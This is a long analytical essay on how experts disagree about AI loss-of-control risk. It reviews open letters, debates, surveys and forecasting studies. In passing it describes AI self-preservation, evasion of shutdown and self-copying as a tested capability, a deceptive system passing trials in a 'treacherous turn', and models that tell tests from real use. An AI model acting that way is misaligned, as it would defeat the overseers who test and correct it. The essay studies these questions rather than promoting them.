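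Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, agreed with Mitchell that language models were far from general intelligence. But he was worried, and signed a letter asking for a pause. He distinguished the risk of superintelligence from the risk of mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. His position shows why doubts about what machines can do shouldn't be read as confidence that people can control them. Weizenbaum had feared much less capable programs for similar reasons.

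### What the letters asked people to affirm

The letter Marcus signed was the first of three well-known statements. The Future of Life Institute published it in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second, a single sentence that Obsolete quotes in full. The Future of Life Institute published the third in October 2025.

| Statement | What signatories affirmed | What it contained about control |
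|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A question about whether to risk losing control of civilisation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence before there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | A condition for lifting the ban |

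The pause letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, so someone could sign it out of concern about either. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT interviewed some of its early signatories and found that relatively few were mainly afraid of human extinction. Many were more concerned about the pace of competition between companies.

The extinction statement didn't ask anyone to slow down. It also didn't specify how extinction might happen, so someone who feared only engineered viruses could sign it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that several hundred AI researchers signed the statement, but that it doesn't explicitly refer to loss of control. The superintelligence statement comes closest to addressing loss of control, but someone who thought disaster unlikely could still sign it because they wanted proof of safety first.

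The signatories of the three statements differ accordingly. Bengio signed all three. Hinton signed the last two but not the pause letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed only the extinction statement, which contained no specific request to his company.

The number of signatures is an even worse guide to opinion in the field. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and more than 100,000 signed the superintelligence statement, but anyone could sign either one online, whether or not they worked in AI. Early on, someone added LeCun's name to the pause letter, and he had to deny signing it. The extinction statement began with about 350 names because its organisers were looking for experts and public figures.

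In July 2023 the BCS, a British professional body for computing, published a letter with the opposite message. Improve the News' *Open Letter* summarises it in its headline as saying that AI is "not a threat to humanity". More than 1,300 people signed the letter, nearly four times as many as had first signed the extinction statement in May. The higher count doesn't show that experts had changed their minds about the risk of extinction, because the organiser, the mailing list and the text were all different.

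### The debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, took up the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for the resolution, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points towards LeCun and Mitchell, which makes the final result about 64 to 36. The swing made them the winners under the debate's rules, although nearly two thirds of the audience still supported the resolution.

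The swing is too small to mean much. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the people who replied may not have been typical of the audience. Another reported figure for the final vote, 61 per cent, would double the swing. The resolution also didn't state how likely a threat had to be, so two listeners who both saw a 1 per cent chance of extinction could have voted on opposite sides.

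Three of the speakers, Bengio, Tegmark and LeCun, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves one day, and thought that a badly designed one would be dangerous. They disagreed about whether developers would hold back until they knew how to make such machines safe. Mitchell disagreed with all three because she thought such machines were too remote to be worth the attention.

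Tegmark had good reason to doubt that developers would hold back. He told The Hub that people had long advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that companies had since done both. LeCun could reply that the systems were still too weak to make such restraint necessary.

Tegmark also described how people could lose control of AI without any machine rebelling. If AI makes better decisions than managers and generals, companies and armies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Each might prefer that everyone kept people in charge, but still hand over more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind. LeCun's assurance that people will refuse to build dangerous machines doesn't address this risk, because each machine could be safe and obedient when its owner first uses it.

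### The charge of distraction

Other critics thought the whole debate did harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter within days. They argued that the letter stirred up fear of imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting the workers who label data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. Talk of machines escaping control can also hide who is responsible, just as a benefits clerk can by saying that the computer decided.

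A related complaint is that fear of extinction benefits large companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and can lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. That October, Ng accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source software, which anyone can use and change. Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

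Hinton's reply shows that the worry isn't just a corporate invention, but companies can still exploit a sincere worry. So it makes sense to judge each proposed rule by its likely effects. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. At least in that case, the large companies did not think the rules would benefit them.

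The claim about distraction is easier to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or false information. Overall, participants remained more concerned about present harms.

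This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both problems. It is weaker evidence about governments and charities, because money spent on one kind of research can't also pay for another. But some measures help with both problems. For example, an outside inspector with access to a company's model can check it for discrimination and for signs that it resists correction.

### Can institutions keep AI normal?

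In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed case for expecting people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argued that AI would change the world about as much as electricity had, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, people have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change the way they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories to use them.

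Narayanan and Kapoor thought this delay would give people time to correct mistakes, especially in hospitals, banks and other places where errors can do serious harm and regulators are strict. They also distinguished intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its access allows, and people decide how much access to give it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay up to £5,000 of invoices a day. If the limit holds, the agent can't lose the company more than £5,000 a day by paying invoices, however clever it is and whatever its goals.

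This is a modern form of the containment claim, and the approach has an advantage over relying on the model's good behaviour. When someone asks a model to write a polite email to a stranger, the request often doesn't reveal whether they are a salesman or a fraudster, but the email provider can see that the same account has sent 50,000 such emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted governments to put more effort into such defences and making society resilient, and less into keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands.

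Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that AI was spreading faster than this account allows. Many doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. But a doctor asking a chatbot for advice is very different from a hospital letting it prescribe drugs, so rapid use of the first kind doesn't refute the argument.

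The best criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that slow adoption elsewhere gives people little protection if the danger arises inside the AI laboratories. A company that uses its own model to help design the next one doesn't have to persuade a cautious hospital or rebuild a factory. Its engineers can give the model wide access the day after they finish training it, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor expected systems to earn access gradually by proving reliable in less important tasks, but a machine planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass those trials too. They regarded deception as an engineering problem that researchers could detect and correct, which may be right but assumes much of what the other side doubts.

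That November, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several members of the AI Futures Project about the views they shared. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether institutions can control AI was therefore about what kind of AI those institutions would soon face.

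### Three editions of one report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international report on what experts as a group believed about AI safety, and Bengio became its chair. Its first three editions show how a large group of experts described their disagreement over time.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because they weren't capable enough. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and others saw "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity".

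The contributors also gave some reasons for reassurance. Better training methods had made some of the more capable recent systems easier to control. Even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses had spread until nobody could recall them, yet they had not brought down the internet. Still, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, formally objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did.

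The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the three opinions but described the third as a "modest-likelihood" risk instead of a "low-likelihood" one. It also defined loss of control more strictly. In 2024 the term had meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they were clearly causing harm. Now it meant that systems operated outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The writers still found that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but reported modest progress towards them.

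The change of one adjective is weak evidence that opinion had shifted, because the contributors hadn't voted on either wording and the group had grown from 75 experts to nearly 100. The new word could reflect greater worry, different writers or an editor's wish to avoid prejudging the odds, and only a repeated survey of the same people could show which.

The February 2026 edition again reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was, and that existing systems could not yet cause one. The evidence had changed more. The report described early signs of the relevant capabilities and noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

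## 2022 to 2026: surveys that put the question differently

ESPAI asked researchers how probable a catastrophe was. Other surveys have asked people in AI whether they agree with a statement, what worries them most, or whether they expect more benefit than harm. A newspaper can report that a third of the field fears a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war, or that almost nobody worries about extinction, depending on which result it picks.

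### Is a catastrophe plausible?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with 32 statements about their field. One statement was that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed.

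That is fewer than 120 people. Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of all researchers who had. More than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter, and 58 per cent lived in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of members of the field's professional association.

A bigger problem is that people may understand "plausible" differently. One reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by a member of the survey team, pointed out that some people might use the word for anything with at least a 1 per cent chance, and others for anything that isn't quite impossible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent might still disagree with the survey's statement, because she calls things plausible only when she thinks they're fairly likely. So although 36 per cent is close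 to the share of ESPAI respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, the two figures don't measure the same belief.

The statement is also only partly about control. According to the post, respondents interpreted it in many ways, and some thought of a system that fails in an unfamiliar situation and sets off a weapons launch. Suppose a warning program mistakes rare weather for missiles, and the officers on duty trust it. Its decision then starts a war, even though the officers could have overruled it at any time. This is much closer to Wiener's worry about speed and misplaced trust than to the fear of a machine that resists its makers.

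Some respondents objected that AI doesn't make decisions at all. They argued that people choose a system's training data, design and use, so every "decision" goes back to a human one. Samuel made much the same argument in 1960, and it has the same weakness here. Others said they would have agreed if the question had used a milder comparison than nuclear war.

Women (46 per cent) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53 per cent) agreed more often than respondents as a whole. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups have already suffered more than their share of harm from technology. In ESPAI, by contrast, women expected fewer extreme outcomes than men did. The surveys may differ because ESPAI's questions are about much more capable machines, while the NLP statement also covers failures of fairly ordinary ones. But only about 80 women answered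 the NLP survey, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Guessing what colleagues think

Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement, by choosing a band such as 20 to 40 per cent. For the catastrophe statement, the average guess was 37 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Their average guess was far too high for the statement that bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP. They guessed that 47 per cent would agree, and 17 per cent did.

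The accuracy of the average guess about catastrophe may be partly luck. For nine of the 32 statements, including this one, the average guess was between 35 and 38 per cent, while actual agreement ranged from 30 to 51 per cent. Respondents seem to have guessed a bit over a third whenever they thought a view was unpopular but not rare. The average can also be accurate when most individual guesses are not. If half the respondents had chosen the lowest band and half the band from 60 to 80 per cent, the average would have been 40, and nearly everyone would have been far off.

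Still, the result helps show whether worried researchers were keeping quiet, as they may have done in the 1970s. If many had been doing so in 2022, respondents should have underestimated how common the worry was, but on average they didn't.

The figure reached the public in April 2023 through an annual report on AI from Stanford University. Fortune (2023) wrote that many experts expected a watershed moment for society, but that 36 per cent "don't mean that as a positive". Most of the 36 per cent, however, probably expected future NLP research to be good for the world on the whole. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents expected this, and 32 per cent of them also found a catastrophe plausible. The share was 60 per cent among the other respondents, but there were far fewer of them.

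### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question required no forecast and offered no list of dangers. The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included a written reply to this question.

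The researchers read the answers and gave each one up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent of answers got the label "existential risk". O’Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

However, "existential risk" is too narrow a label for the question of control. The UCL team used at least six labels that could cover a worry about losing control.

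| Label | Share of answers (per cent) | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0 | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4 | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Human in the loop | 1.9 | Too little human oversight of AI decisions |
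| Safety | 1.6 | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

These shares add up to 13.9 per cent, but the true total is probably lower because one answer could have several labels (all the labels in the survey add up to about 137 per cent). The total must be at least 4.0 per cent, the largest single share. So between 4 and 14 per cent of answers were about something like loss of control, and the upper figure includes some very vague ones. The "human in the loop" answers are closest to Weizenbaum's fear that people would hand over decisions and nobody would be responsible for them.

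Even 14 per cent is well below the share who worried about how humans use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25 per cent of answers had at least one of the labels "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" and "uncritical use". So loss of control was not the main worry of most researchers in 2024, however one groups the labels.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. Their own survey gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed, although the survey did not define AGI. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who disagreed, but the shares were only 5 per cent and 1 per cent. So it is common to expect AGI and worry mainly about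 misuse. A person can hold both views because she thinks AGI will be easy to control or is a long way off, or because she is more afraid of what people will do with it.

### How one researcher could give all of these answers

The UCL result may be consistent with ESPAI, even though between 38 and 51 per cent of ESPAI respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance. For example, suppose a researcher called Lena works on artificial speech. She thinks AI will do a great deal for medicine, and she puts the chance that it causes human extinction or something similar at 10 per cent. Last month a fraudster used a copy of Lena's voice to phone her mother and took most of her mother's savings.

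In ESPAI, Lena answers 10 per cent. In the NLP survey, she agrees that a catastrophe is plausible. When the UCL team asks what one thing worries her most, she writes about criminals who clone voices, and the team classifies her answer as malicious use. Asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, she says yes. She can give all four answers without contradicting herself or changing her mind, because someone who worries most about one risk can still think another is worth guarding against.

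If both surveys were accurate and described the same population, at least 24 per cent of researchers would be like Lena, giving catastrophe a 10 per cent chance or more without naming anything like loss of control as their main worry. That is the gap between the at least 38 per cent who would give catastrophe that chance and the at most 14 per cent who would name such a worry. The figure is rough because the two populations aren't quite the same, but ESPAI points in the same direction, since more of its respondents were seriously concerned about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

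The reverse is possible too. Lena's colleague Tom puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent but names it his greatest worry, because nobody could recover from it. His answer counts towards the 3.4 per cent, even though he thinks extinction much less likely than Lena does.

The UCL team did not ask whether AI could wipe out humanity, so its results don't show that only 3 per cent of AI researchers believe it could. Nor does ESPAI show that extinction is what researchers fear most. ESPAI's question is more relevant to deciding whether to take precautions against losing control, because a 10 per cent chance of a permanent disaster matters even if people are thinking about other problems. The UCL answers are more useful for learning which problems researchers raise unprompted.

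The survey's most reassuring figure is hard to use for either purpose. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Lena is among the 87 per cent, as are people who think loss of control is impossible and people who think the benefits and the risks are both enormous.

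### What the two teams say about each other

O’Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future. They also note that its organisers focus on existential risk, and write that its framing "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers".

The point about forecasting is fair, and Grace largely accepts it. The point about diversity is weaker. ESPAI's answers range from zero to very high probabilities, which shows considerable disagreement, and the survey also covers dangers other than extinction. AI Impacts explains that half the respondents were asked about dangers such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before any question mentioned extinction. But AI Impacts chose those dangers, while the UCL respondents could write whatever they liked.

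Grace had already answered people who suspected that AI Impacts wanted to please its funders. She wrote that money for such work had been easy to find, and that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then feel obliged to put bias back in. This answers the charge of deliberate distortion well, but it doesn't quite address the subtler worry that people who care about existential risk will ask more questions about it, and that respondents who have just read several such questions may take the risk more seriously.

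AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey mainly for its methods. It published its comments in 2025, when the UCL team had released only its first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). AI Impacts complained that the survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, that the team didn't seem to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias, that it was unclear how the team had chosen its population, and that the team had thrown out a fifth of the completed surveys.

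The 2026 paper answers the complaint about the population by giving the subject categories and dates, and by stating that names were selected at random. It also reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which is nearly twice the figure AI Impacts used, but both figures are correct because they measure different things.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Began the survey | 15% (gave at least one answer) | 7.6% (7,595 people) |
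| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% (5,318 people) |
| Analysed | 15% (2,778 people) | 4.3% (4,260 people) |

ESPAI did better on every count. AI Impacts paid respondents and the UCL team didn't, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the UCL team's email addresses had probably also stopped working, since its list of papers went back to 2020. O'Donovan and colleagues write that they analysed only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. It is a little odd that so many people would finish a survey without doing that, but there is no obvious reason why their opinions about AI would differ.

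The low response rate makes the exact figure uncertain, but the finding that most researchers put something other than existential risk first is fairly safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of everyone invited would have named existential risk. To make up only 3.4 per cent of the answers, those people must have been about a third as likely to respond as everyone else. That would be surprising, since people with a strong worry usually like to be asked about it.

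Both surveys depend on where the organisers looked for researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to conferences on AI and ethics, which ESPAI's list of venues leaves out. She had ignored her own invitation to ESPAI, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Her concern about who replies applies at least as much to the UCL survey, which offered strangers no money for taking part.

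The UCL survey also adds little information about researchers at the leading AI companies, whom ESPAI covers poorly. Seventy-seven per cent of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest included public servants as well as company staff. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers worried more about hype and jobs than university researchers did, but reported no difference on existential risk or control.

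### Three more surveys, and whether they are about control

In 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This result does not show whether respondents thought people could control an AGI built another way.

In the NLP survey, many of the respondents who found a catastrophe plausible did not believe in scaling. A catastrophe seemed plausible to 36 per cent of respondents, but only 17 per cent believed in scaling. Even if every believer in scaling also found a catastrophe plausible, roughly half of those who found it plausible did not believe in scaling.

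In the AAAI survey, 77 per cent of respondents also preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This answer is a little more relevant to control, because someone who feared losing control of AI would presumably give it, but so would someone worried about other risks, such as biased hiring software.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the American public's views on AI with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. People want regulation for many reasons, including privacy and jobs, so this is at most indirect evidence of their views on control. In 2022, 41 per cent of the NLP researchers wanted governments to regulate their field, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether experts' support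 for regulation has grown.

Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group them by their patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 40.9 per cent, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 20.6 per cent were simply positive and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. Members of the public were less often ambivalent (21.2 per cent) or positive (4.4 per cent) and more often sceptical (25.3 per cent).

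This survey does more than the other two to explain how the UCL and ESPAI results fit together, because Bao and colleagues found that the most common kind of researcher is one like Lena, who expects a lot of good from AI and also sees serious risks. But they grouped people by how much risk they saw in AI's effects on society, so the size of the ambivalent group doesn't show how many of its members were thinking about loss of control.

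## 2020 to 2026: studies of why experts disagree

People who know the same technology disagree widely about its risks, and counting their opinions doesn't explain why. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggested that some of the scepticism arises because many researchers have never come across the reasons for worrying.

### Tools and agents

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. The shares Field reports for each occupation are consistent with a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey.

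Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, so they were close to what sceptics say. The table shows five of the statements, with the share of respondents who agreed with each and each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
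|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

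(Field's abstract gives the first figure as 78 per cent.)

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think that people overstate its risks and can always switch it off. Field called this the "controllable tool" view. Those who expected AI to develop drives of its own were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned, and Field called this the "uncontrollable agent" view. Respondents with the "controllable tool" view also wanted AGI sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

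Samuel would have fitted the first group in 1960, but Wiener fits neither group well, because his argument about speed doesn't require the machine to have its own drives.

The two views are also not sharply separate. In the table, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent that people overstate these risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, although Field counts the first as an "agent" belief and the second as a "tool" belief. The two answers are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Field treated two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

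### Have the sceptics just not heard the arguments?

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, a claim that grew out of Omohundro's argument about drives. But in the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

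People who knew the term were less likely to expect AI to remain a tool (29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of the others). They were also more likely to disagree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

Even this weak link doesn't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, because people can know an argument without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 30 per cent accepted much of the conclusion without knowing the term well. Field also asked about ordinary machine learning terms, and 43 per cent had either never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" or only heard of it. Many of them probably use the method every week, since the term is the textbook name for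 choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples.

People may also learn the terms because they are already worried. Someone who fears losing control of AI may apply for a safety fellowship and learn them there. About 26 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Only about 4 of them (15 per cent) agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the averages in the table suggest that seven safety researchers rated this statement, and their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed. If all seven knew the term, then 4 of the other 19 who knew it agreed, or 21 per cent. With so few people, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

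The best way to separate these explanations is to give people the arguments and see whether their opinions change. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four texts to read, then had them rate the statements again. Three were warnings, including an excerpt from Russell's 2014 essay, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Since only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, Field could have detected only a large effect. A short excerpt may also be too little to change a researcher's mind.

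*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

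Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. This suggests that hearing the arguments for the first time makes people more worried. But before the event, people who already knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. If familiarity had a large and lasting effect, the people who knew the arguments should have given higher estimates.

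However, this was an unusual audience. The median estimate was already in the 40 to 60 per cent range before Soares spoke, and people who know his arguments and reject them were unlikely to come to hear them again. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is better evidence because its respondents hadn't chosen to attend a talk about extinction. In that survey too, having thought little about the subject made no difference to the median estimate.

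### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main problem, sceptics should change their minds after studying them for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, came close to testing this.

In 2022 FRI held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Scott Alexander, who had put it at 33 per cent, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that it was awkward for him to be so far from both groups. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it comes from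 questions that were settled much sooner, and nobody can yet check which group is better at forecasting the year 2100.

FRI then ran an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

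The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the discussions weren't the reason for their changes.

This is strong evidence that a person can understand the arguments and remain unconvinced. FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, though one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the important point that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which the concerned group had put first in its own summary. However, FRI chose the participants because their views were so far apart, and a conference author with no firm opinion might be easier to persuade.

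The two groups agreed on some questions that people often assume are behind the dispute. Both thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. Such outcomes included extinction and a great fall in population or in human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this agreement its main point, but the groups still disagreed greatly about how much time people have. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

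The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements arose because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Warwick had made the same comparison in 1997.

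The sceptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which is often wise. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is only about 3 per cent. But the concerned group thought that *avoiding* catastrophe required many things to go right. If five things must go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have gone right, the chance of catastrophe is about 41 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome a person takes to be the default, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that.

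### What evidence would help

FRI's participants found few questions whose answers would bring their views closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find models able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between their views.

The same news usually moves both sides in the same direction, so it does not necessarily bring them closer together. If testers found such abilities, for example, a sceptic might go from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent and a concerned person from 25 to 28, which would leave them further apart. The concerned participants were also mostly waiting to see how alignment research went, while the sceptics were waiting to see lethal technologies or AI that really tried to gain power.

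The disagreement seems to be more about the world than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the premises on which each pair first differed. On existential risk, 40 per cent of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values.

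In their comparison, for example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues summed up the whole debate as design versus emergence, meaning whether makers can foresee and control what AI does or whether its abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. Turing and Samuel had already disagreed about much the same thing.

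The sample is podcast guests, though, many of whom are there because they argue well in public. A guest whose argument appears in hundreds of pairs also counts far more than one whose argument appears in a few. The method can show where arguments conflict, but not why anyone came to believe them.

### Serious harm and extinction

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may still expect it to do serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, the median AI expert 62, and the median member of the public 35. Respondents most often expected such an event to come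 from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires a machine that resists control.

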